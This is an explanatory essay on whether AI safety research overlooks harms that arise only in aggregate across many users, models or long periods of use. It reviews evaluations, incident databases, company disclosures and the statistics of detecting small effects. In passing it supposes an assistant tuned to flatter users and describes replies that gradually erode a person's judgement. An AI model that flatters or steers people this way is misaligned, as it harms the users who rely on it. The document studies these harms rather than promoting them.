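# The unit of analysis in AI safety research and the harms that no single model causes

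## What the argument claims and where it came from

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the technical work examines one model at a time. Researchers give the model a question or task and score what it does. Since the late 2010s, a number of writers have argued that this approach misses some harms that appear only when many people rely on many AI systems over months or years. They argue that the combined effect may be harmful even if each answer is acceptable.

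The argument depends on a concept from social science, the unit of analysis. A textbook chapter, *Unit of analysis and unit of observation*, defines it as the entity a researcher wants to draw conclusions about, which may differ from what the researcher observes. Trochim's *Unit of Analysis* gives the example of two school classes. If a researcher compares the children's test scores, the unit is the child, since each child has a score. If the researcher compares classroom climate, the unit is the class, since climate is a property of the class as a whole.

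Car exhaust shows why the choice of unit of analysis matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted in its fact sheet *Automobile Emissions* (1994) that a single car generally emits little, yet private cars were the largest polluter in many cities because the emissions of millions of vehicles add up. The EPA now puts today's vehicles at 98 to 99 percent cleaner than those of the late 1960s for the pollutants behind smog. Still, an inspector who tests cars one by one could pass every car in a city without learning whether the air is fit to breathe, because that also depends on how many cars there are and how far people drive them. The remedy can still apply to individual cars, since a city that finds its air dirty may well respond with a stricter limit on each car's exhaust.

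The unit of analysis in AI safety research could be an output, a model, a user or a whole population. Safety testers usually collect outputs from a model and draw a conclusion about that model. A diffuse harm shows only in the total of many uses, and it can occur even when no single output or model is faulty. This definition excludes the more familiar problem of rare but obvious failures. A chatbot that gives plainly dangerous advice once in a million conversations will hurt many people if it has enough users, but anyone who reads one of those dangerous conversations can see the fault, and a large enough test of the model could catch it.

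### The argument in four steps

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. In full it runs as follows.

1. Safety research defines a failure as something that one system does in one episode, such as a conversation or a task.
2. Some harms exist only in aggregate. They belong to the total of many episodes, and no one episode contains them.
3. Research and blame attach only to failures that fit the definition in step 1.
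4. So the aggregate harms go unseen, and nobody answers for them.

Work within the field supports the opening description of it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) studied accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Their research problems concern learning systems that have the wrong objective, have an objective that is impractical to check often, or behave badly while they learn. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) described current safety techniques as "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety evaluations on similar grounds, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures for responsible AI, found that most of them target isolated components, particularly the model or its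 outputs.

The claim about how safety research defines failure fits the field's practice better than its stated aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that AI safety is not just about individual systems, and it calls for analysis of how deployments interact with social, economic and political structures to create risks that tests of individual systems might miss. It adds that such broad audits are not common.

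The example of the cars makes it hard to dispute that aggregate harms can exist. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which deals with emotional harm, describes an AI version in which some harms build up through gradual exposure over a conversation, so a reviewer cannot necessarily flag any one output as wrong. Whether AI systems actually cause such harm, and how much, is an empirical question.

The word "only" in step 3 is the weakest point in the argument. Taken strictly, it is false, because some people do study these harms. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes treating AI use as epidemiologists treat air pollution, as something to which a whole population is exposed. Replacing "only" with "mostly" gives a weaker conclusion, that few people look for these harms and that they may look in the wrong places. *Bridging the Gap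 in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the literatures of AI safety and AI ethics, gives some evidence for this version. The idea that safe individual systems may be unsafe together was the rarest theme in its comparison, with just six papers engaging with it across the two fields.

### Four ways in which episodes add up

Harm can accumulate across users. Parikh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's attitudes shifted when they wrote with the help of a biased model. A shift too small to matter in one writer could matter a lot in a country where millions write with the same model.

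Harm can accumulate in one person over time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over time the person finds it harder to consider other explanations.

Harm can accumulate across models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes the worry that AI agents that share some components could share weaknesses, so that an applicant wrongly rejected by one company's hiring tool might also be rejected by every other company whose tool uses the same model.

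The effects of AI use can also spread through shared surroundings. Parikh and colleagues note that one person's dealings with an AI system can change what an algorithm shows to that person's peers. A person who never opens a chatbot may therefore still be affected by other people's use.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these cases than for others. An experiment supports the shift in writers' attitudes, but applying that result to a whole country is an extrapolation. Li and colleagues say their scenario is an illustration, not proof that assistants behave this way. They also mention research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least temporarily. The hiring case, as described here, is hypothetical.

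A single harm may also combine several of the four. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) is about AI agents that communicate with and imitate one another. It distinguishes between drift caused by local exchanges, coalitions that form in groups, and cascades that run through a whole population of agents. Such a cascade would pass from model to model and also change the surroundings in which each agent acts next.

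### Unmeasured harm and harm without an owner

The argument's conclusion is that nobody measures the harm and that nobody is to blame for it. Either claim can be true without the other.

The EPA could identify private cars as the main source of city air pollution, but no single driver's car made the air bad. Philosophers call this difficulty in assigning blame the problem of many hands.

For the reverse, suppose that one company tunes its assistant to flatter people because flattery brings them back, and that it never studies what months of flattery do to them. Any harm would be diffuse and unmeasured, but that one company would clearly be accountable for it, because it chose to tune the assistant this way, knew it had done so and could undo it.

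Work on groups of AI agents already separates the two problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats failures that coincide or compound one another as a matter for AI safety, and the diffusion of accountability as a matter for ethics.

Li and colleagues help explain why the two still tend to appear together. They give three reasons why accumulating harms are harder to see than catastrophes. The first is salience, because people can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. The second is measurement, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline before they can detect gradual change. The third is attribution. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both.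 Until researchers know which happened, they have no grounds for blaming anyone, however well they measure the isolation.

Their thesis, which they call trajectory neglect, is narrower than the four-step argument and easier to defend. They argue that researchers should not conclude that a system is safe for sustained use merely because testers found no unacceptable response in a sample of its outputs. This holds even if long use turns out to be harmless, because the sample could not have shown whether it was.

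### Structural risk

The idea that harm can occur when no single system fails and no single person misbehaves entered the discussion of AI risk largely through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare. At the time, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically (for instance, to make deepfakes), and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended (for instance, a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes).

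Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who hold either view tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But technology may have changed everyone's incentives earlier in the chain.

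Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway as their historical example. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, Europe's interlocking train schedules forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to illustrate this type of cause, and they acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered.

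Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective alongside the misuse and accident perspectives. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines what would happen if a malicious person had different motives or less access. Someone who thinks about accidents imagines what would happen if an engineer were more careful. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour would make harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would barely affect the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

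Structural risk and diffuse harm overlap, but each can occur without the other. One of the article's main examples of structural risk is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped states find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, each side might fear losing its ability to strike back, and in a crisis even a defensively minded state would feel pressure to escalate first. A war that began this way would be a structural harm, but nobody would describe it as the sum of many small uses of AI, and the fighting need not involve AI. Conversely, a biased writing assistant can cause diffuse harm by shifting its users' opinions without altering anyone's incentives.

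The newer argument can take the counterfactual from the article, but the answer differs between diffuse harms. If most people write with the same biased model, changing that model would remove much of the harm, and its developer can make the change. If ten companies' hiring tools share a flawed component, fixing one company's tool still leaves the applicant rejected by the other nine. Only fixing the shared component, or coordinated action by the companies, would do much good.

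Later readers sometimes took "structural" to be a third category of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argued against this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They wrote that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, and that accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. So it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, only how much the incentives matter in a given case.

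Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already made the point in 2019, using the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed poor computer vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that system off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

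In the discussion below the *Clarifications* post, one reader objected even to calling the Uber case an "accident", because the engineers had made a decision. The reply was that malice, incompetence and incentives are often mixed together when things go wrong. The case is also a reason not to assume that harm with structural causes is invisible. The pressures came from the company and the market, but the failure happened in one car, and a test of that car could have found it.

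### A gap by design

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from highly capable AI. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Its definition of structural risks keeps the counterfactual from 2019: they are harms that arise from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. One example is a world in which everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, and so locks in the assistant's values.

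They then put all structural risks out of scope. They argue that these risks often need individual approaches, and that an AI developer is badly placed to deal with them because such risks often call for new norms or institutions. They add that these risks develop slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. They think better alignment techniques would still help by giving governments a practical way to regulate how models behave.

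Shah and colleagues defend the single model as the right unit for misalignment. They define misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they hold that one has to look at the wider setting in which people use the system. This counts against any version of the argument that calls the harms no single model causes a blind spot, because the company's researchers described those harms, explained why per-model methods would not reach them and left them for future work. One can still object that a reasoned decision about scope can leave a harm as unattended as an oversight would.

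Some critics think that safety research is right to stop there. *Risk of What* supports a wider notion of safety that includes psychological harm, but opposes including systemic harms as such. It argues that safety engineers would then have to guard against "a whole host of undesirable outcomes", and that their existing methods for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks would be inadequate. This objection is about who should deal with systemic harms and with what tools, so it can be right even if every harm in the argument is real. A mechanic who tests exhaust pipes isn't expected to monitor the city's air as well, but somebody else has to, and the critics would need to say who would do the equivalent for AI.

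## How safety tests, incident reports and company disclosures define a failure

The four-step argument starts from the claim that safety research treats a failure as something one system does in one episode. One way to check this claim is to look at where people have to write down what counts as a failure. Before release, developers and researchers design tests and decide which outputs will count against a model. After release, curators of incident databases decide which events to record, and companies decide which risks to mention to their investors.

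### A per-model evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model gives dangerous medical advice. Testers write 1,000 questions about drugs and doses and put each one to the model. A scorer marks every answer as acceptable or dangerous. The scorer may be a doctor, a fixed rule or a second language model following written instructions. If the scorer marks 20 answers as dangerous, the failure rate is 2 percent. The developer compares that rate with a threshold it chose beforehand. If the threshold is 1 percent, the developer holds the model back, retrains it and runs the test again.

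In symbols, the failure rate of a model *m* is

*f(m) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N*

where *N* is the number of prompts and each *y* is 1 if the output to that prompt fails and 0 if it passes. Each *y* depends on a single exchange. It makes no difference to the result how many other people got the same answer, or whether the same person asked a similar question every day for a year.

The design lets anyone who has the prompts and scoring rules repeat the test later, or run it on a competitor's model and compare the results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, trace this approach to the older computer science tradition of benchmarks, standard tests that reduce performance to a single score so that researchers can rank systems. A bad score also points to a problem in something the developer controls, so the developer can retrain the model,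 add a filter or delay the release.

Multiplying the failure rate by the amount of use gives a rough estimate of harm. A model that fails once in a million conversations and holds 500 million a day fails 500 times a day. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation. They combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant situations are in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in risk.

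Diffuse harm defeats the calculation. If every output passes, *f(m)* is zero, and zero multiplied by a billion users is still zero.

Part of the problem, though, is pass/fail scoring rather than the unit of analysis. If testers instead rated how far each output leaned towards one side of a political question, on a scale from −1 to 1, a lean of 0.05 would be invisible to someone reading a single answer but could show up clearly in the average of several thousand. This would still be a per-model evaluation. It could not measure whether the lean changes anyone's mind, or what happens when readers talk to one another, but it would give researchers a reason to study those effects.

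### What existing tests measure

The review *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as an example. A capability evaluation checks whether a system tends to make factual errors. A human interaction evaluation studies whether people believe those errors, which depends on who they are and how the product presents its answers. A systemic impact evaluation studies broader effects, such as those on public trust in shared media, which also depend on whether a society has fact-checkers and other reliable sources.

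Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, gathered the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The team thinks large product announcements contributed to this pattern, because developers mainly published capability evaluations with them. The team's method may also have exaggerated the pattern somewhat, because it counted only evaluations that researchers had already applied to a generative AI system. Most of those systems were new in 2023, and studying a labour market takes much longer than running a set of prompts.

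The same paper is some evidence that the field had noticed aggregate harms. Its systemic layer includes the loss of variety that may follow when everyone uses similar models. It also notes that some effects are hard to detect in individual users but become obvious across a whole system.

*Measuring What Matters* reviewed 791 measures for responsible AI. Of these, 57.3 percent assessed the model, 42.6 percent the output, 25.4 percent the interaction between user and output, and 16.2 percent the data. The shares overlap because one measure can assess several components. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assessed the model or its output, whereas 96.4 percent of trust measures assessed the interaction between user and output. Most of the papers reviewed date from 2017 to August 2023, and they are about ethics principles, so the figures apply to safety testing only by analogy.

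A measure applied to one model can still detect a harm that no single output contains. Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, compares how often a system decides in favour of people from different groups. If a lending model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another, an auditor might find each rejection defensible and see the disparity only in the totals. Fairness researchers have looked for this kind of failure for years, though usually by adding up the outputs of one system. The premise is therefore overstated if it means that researchers recognise only failures within a single episode.

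The best source on the current state of safety testing is Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 percent test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Only two look for unforeseen risks. One of these, LLMArena, tests several AI agents together, where they may start to follow one another.

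The review also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks use pass or fail rates as their main or only measure, a measure that discards small differences that might matter in aggregate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the dividing lines. Yu and colleagues did not sort the benchmarks by unit of analysis, so their review does not show what share of them covers more than a single model.

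Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, restate the premise for systems now in use. They argue that the most neglected failures resemble normal operation, arise across several components and build up over time. Such failures can also weaken the human oversight that would otherwise catch them. For example, an organisation may have a human reviewer check a machine's recommendations but give that person too little time, evidence or authority to overrule them. Testing the model's outputs would not reveal this problem. The article, a perspective piece, offers no estimate of how common such failures are.

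The research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore is the best evidence against the premise. More than 100 people contributed to it, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Its priorities include system safety assessment, which covers the organisation around a model as well as the model. If a company's tests turn up worrying behaviour, the risk depends partly on whether staff escalate the problem or play it down. The contributors also want real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with the cautious, gradual release that drug developers use. They concede that researchers greatly neglect effects on society and that audits of whole systems are uncommon. The definition of a failure has therefore widened more in research plans than in the tests that researchers run.

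### Testing for human impact with simulated users

A test can measure effects on people and still score one model at a time. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure whether models support or undermine their users' wellbeing.

The initial 809 metrics came from domain experts and existing benchmarks. Each describes a behaviour that a reader could spot in a conversation. A model passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and the other 349 by avoiding an undesirable one, such as encouraging excessive use.

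For every metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with one version for a teenage user and one for an adult. A second language model then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with the model under test. In one of the team's examples, a learner torn between a design course and a programming course presses the model to choose for them, and may mention an approaching enrolment deadline to add pressure. A third model read the finished conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. With 809 metrics and ten models under test, this came to 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

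The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 percent. Their weakest area was learning and skill development, where the pass rates were 45.9 percent for helpful behaviour and 16.3 percent for avoiding harmful behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues reported that the models differed more in avoiding harm (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in being helpful (15.9 points). A school could use such scores to choose an assistant, and the developer of a low-scoring model would learn that a rival had done better.

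The percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the team instructed the simulated user to try to provoke a failure. Reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of the conversations they sampled. The judge was also imperfect. Its verdict matched that of the majority of outside experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed.

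Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticise tests that use only one question and one answer, because some behaviour becomes worrying only through repetition. Six-turn conversations are better, but they cannot show whether anyone learns less or grows lonelier, because no person takes part in them. The 16.3 percent means that the models, under pressure, usually did things that the experts consider bad for learning, such as finishing a student's work without teaching them. Finding out whether students then learn less would require following students. The team accepts that researchers must eventually connect the behaviours to outcomes in real people.

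The models also shared many weaknesses, which a ranking hides. One was poor support for learning, so a student who switched to a better-ranked assistant might find the same weakness there. Average pass rates do not show how often this would happen, because ten models can have the same average and fail in different scenarios. But the team tested every model on the same scenarios, so the results for each scenario could be used to estimate it.

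### Whether safety belongs to the model

ImpactBench assigns each model a score for its effect on people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that most safety questions can be answered by looking at the model alone. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that one has to specify where and how people will use a model before asking whether it is safe.

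Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model is not given when it writes the email. So the only way to make it refuse phishing requests would be to make it refuse to write emails.

On disinformation, Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research which found that true but misleading content did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. Propagandists could therefore ask an accurate model to summarise real news stories and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners.

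The essay limits its claim in several ways. It is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. It treats some content, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as wrong whatever anyone does with it, and wants developers to train models to refuse such requests. It also says that studying the model makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on its bad legal or medical advice. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with a number of these points but objects to blanket statements. The reply argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that working out which is which takes skill.

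The essay supports only a slightly wider unit of analysis. In the phishing case, the harm happens in a single episode, and an investigator who saw the email, the fake web page and the emptied bank account would recognise the failure at once. With diffuse harm, an investigator could know the full context of every use and still find nothing wrong with any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to this problem when they discuss monitoring. They expect analysts to identify misuse more easily by looking back over an account with hundreds of queries than by judging each query as it arrives.

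They also suggest that people keep treating safety as a property of the model because that would be convenient for everyone. A company could establish before release that its model was safe, and it would be liable only if that assurance turned out to be false. They write that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once context matters.

### What counts as an incident

Incident records start from harm that has already happened, so they may include harms that tests miss. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. If harm could plausibly follow but has not yet done so, the OECD calls the situation a hazard. The definition of an incident requires an event, but not a faulty output or even a faulty system.

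*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collects 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It counts a harmful event or continuous episode, and any lawsuit or investigation that follows, as one incident. Two of its examples involve Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2024. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their income and press freedom. Someone reading individual search results might have found nothing wrong with them, whereas anyone reading the Gemini conversation could see the fault.

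The study's coding rules assign each incident to one of Weidinger's three layers and class a harm that exists only in aggregate as systemic. Two language models did the coding, and the team checked the main model's coding against a human's on 100 incidents. Of the 1,894 incidents that the team could compare with company filings, 1,107 arose at the capability layer, 472 in human interaction and 315, or about 17 percent, at the systemic layer.

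That is a sizeable minority, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody sees aggregate harms. But it does not measure how much harm is diffuse. The systemic layer covers harm to labour markets, institutions and the environment, including harm that one company causes with one decision. On the other hand, the coders recorded the layer where harm first arose, so a wrong answer that later distorted public debate would count as a capability failure. The databases also depend on what journalists choose to report.

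Aggregate findings do sometimes enter these records. One recorded incident is a 2020 study in which researchers tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five systems showed the gap, which no single mistranscribed sentence would have revealed. In this case, however, the researchers had two groups, a fixed task and a correct transcript to compare against.

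Slow changes are much harder to record as events. Under the coding rules, coders date a harm that built up over time from the first harmful interaction that the sources mention. This works when a person's conversations with a chatbot ended in a crisis, because someone can usually find the first harmful message. But no such message exists when millions of writers each shift their opinions slightly.

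### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues then asked whether companies had warned of the harms their systems were involved in. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The team gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted both the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types.

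Company filings from before and after the event were available for 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents. In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 67 percent of system failures and 2 percent of "social system harms". System failures are cases where a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. Social system harms include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the shared information environment and the concentration of power. Differences between companies do not explain the gap. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66 percent of its own system failures and none of its social system harms.

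The gap also persisted as companies began to write more about AI. Before 2024, companies left the risk type undisclosed in 85 percent of incidents of representational harm, such as demeaning portrayals of a social group. Since then, the share has been 3 percent. For social system harms, it fell from 99 percent to 96 percent.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to differences in whether the people harmed can make a company pay. Someone who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, claim compensation or take their business elsewhere, and any of these may create a financial risk for the company. Disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives any one person a claim. If companies disclose what might cost them money, such harms will seldom appear in their filings. The team observed only the disclosures, not the costs, so it cannot rule out that some social harms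 created a material risk that companies failed to report.

Companies disclosed the risk type for about 40 percent of all systemic incidents, so the 2 percent is not the disclosure rate for diffuse harm. Only 103 of the 169 social system harms arose at the systemic layer. Excluding those harms, the published counts imply that roughly 42 percent of systemic incidents went undisclosed, close to the 44 percent at the capability layer. So being systemic does not seem to be enough to keep a harm out of the filings. This fits the team's explanation, because some systemic harms have victims who can sue. Alphabet's filings, for instance, list infringement of intellectual property among the risks of AI.

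Matching by risk type is also imprecise, because it establishes only that a company named a kind of risk, and many of the passages are very general. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies had disclosed both before and after the event, the main coder found that 43 rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole or about some other system. A stricter match would have found less disclosure. When the team repeated the comparison with broader categories, they found more disclosure and a considerably smaller gap.

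| What counts as a match | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad domain (7 domains) | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer categories by arguing that the broad ones merge unlike harms. With seven domains, a company that warns of inaccurate chatbot answers counts as disclosing damage to the whole information environment. The defence is reasonable, but it means that the size of the gap between 67 and 2 percent depends a good deal on how finely the risks are divided, although the direction of the difference is the same at every level.

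When a filing omits an incident, that is also weak evidence about what the company knows. SEC filings exist to protect investors, and the study does not treat an omission as a breach of the law. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so regulators may hold records of harms that outside researchers cannot count. The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

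## Small effects spread over very many users

When hundreds of millions of people use one product, it may harm many of them by occasionally failing badly or by affecting nearly everyone slightly. Either kind of harm can produce a headline about a million people, but the two call for different research. A large enough test of the model can catch the rare failures, but no number of test conversations will reveal a slight change in the people who use it.

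### Rare failures at scale

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied that percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week.

The figure counts people in distress who wrote to ChatGPT, not bad replies. It does not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since some people in any population this large are suicidal. The figure is also rough, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its numbers considerably. For example, if 15 users in 10,000 are at risk and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag about 100 people who are not at risk along with the 15 who are.

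Estimating how many people receive a bad reply also requires the failure rate in ordinary conversations about suicide. OpenAI gave only a relative change in that rate, an estimated 65 percent fall in replies that did not fully meet its standards. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, its new version of GPT-5 met the standards 91 percent of the time. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported this as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. But OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it said that the error rates do not represent normal use, so multiplying 1.2 million by 9 percent would not estimate how many people receive a bad reply.

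The rarer bad replies are, the larger a test has to be to catch one. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, testers would need about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

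Testers can usually run far fewer conversations than a random sample would require, because they know which kinds to test. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is about suicide, and the model mishandles one in 1,000 of those. Testers would need a random sample of six million conversations to be fairly sure of catching a failure, but only 3,000 if they ran only conversations about suicide.

Better tests do find such failures. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.1 had responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations on the same subject, it did so in only 56 percent of scenarios. The prompts differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic found the weakness with another per-model evaluation and could use the same test to check its next model, Claude Opus 4.5, which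 scored 86 percent.

Outsiders can also find plain failures that would be visible in a single account. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. They wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI disputes the findings.

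### A shift too small to notice

The simplest kind of diffuse harm looks different. Suppose researchers measure loneliness on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that people who score above 70 are in trouble. That threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so 2.28 percent of people score above it.

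Now suppose that using AI adds one point to everybody's score, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. In general, after a shift of *d* standard deviations, the share of people in trouble is

*share = 1 − Φ(2 − d)*

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point. For *d* = 0.1 the share is 2.87 percent. The increase of 0.6 percentage points comes to about 6 million more people in trouble for every billion users, or roughly a quarter more than before.

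Hardly anyone would notice a one-point change in themselves or a friend. A person picked at random from the population after the shift would be lonelier than a person picked at random from the population before it about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there had been no shift.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The scores follow a bell curve, at least near the line.
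- AI moves everyone by the same amount, so the curve slides along without changing shape.
- The shift lasts, and nothing else offsets it.
- Something important changes at 70.

The last of these matters more than it seems to. The 6 million people who cross the line would otherwise have scored between 69 and 70, and each of them is only one point lonelier. If people above 70 tend to stop going to work, for example, crossing the line is a real loss. If 70 is merely a convenient cutoff, the 6 million are no worse affected than anyone else, and it would be more accurate to describe the harm as one point of added loneliness for each of a billion people.

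The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If AI made everyone one point less lonely, the share in trouble would fall to 1.79 percent, or about 4.9 million fewer people per billion. That is less than the 6 million a harmful one-point shift would add, because the bell curve thins out further from the average. Reversing such a harmful shift would spare the full 6 million. A large user base is therefore a reason to care about small effects, good or bad, and anyone who expects harm needs separate evidence for it.

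### How many people a study would need

The obvious way to look for such a shift is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign some people to use an AI system and others not to, then compare the two groups' average scores. Chance alone will make the averages differ a little. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

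By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, which they call 80 percent power. For this the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, 2.80 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

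*n ≈ 15.7 / d²* people in each group.

Because the effect is squared, halving it means that researchers need four times as many people.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Extra people in trouble per billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 million | 63 |
| 0.2 | 13 million | 390 |
| 0.1 | 6 million | 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 1.1 million | 39,200 |

A user study with 100 people in each group can reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.1, the study has only about an 11 percent chance of reaching significance. Any significant result will also overstate the effect, because at this sample size a measured effect must be at least 0.28 to count as significant, which is almost three times the true effect. A run of such studies could leave the impression that most found nothing and a few found something alarming.

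If a study of this size finds no significant effect, the result usually rules out a large average effect on the people studied. It does not show that the product is harmless for a billion users, because it may also be compatible with a shift that puts 6 million more people in trouble.

Researchers could count the people above 70 in each group instead of comparing averages, but they would need about 11,000 people per group to detect the same shift of 0.1. Counting discards the information in all the other scores, much as pass/fail scoring does in tests of models.

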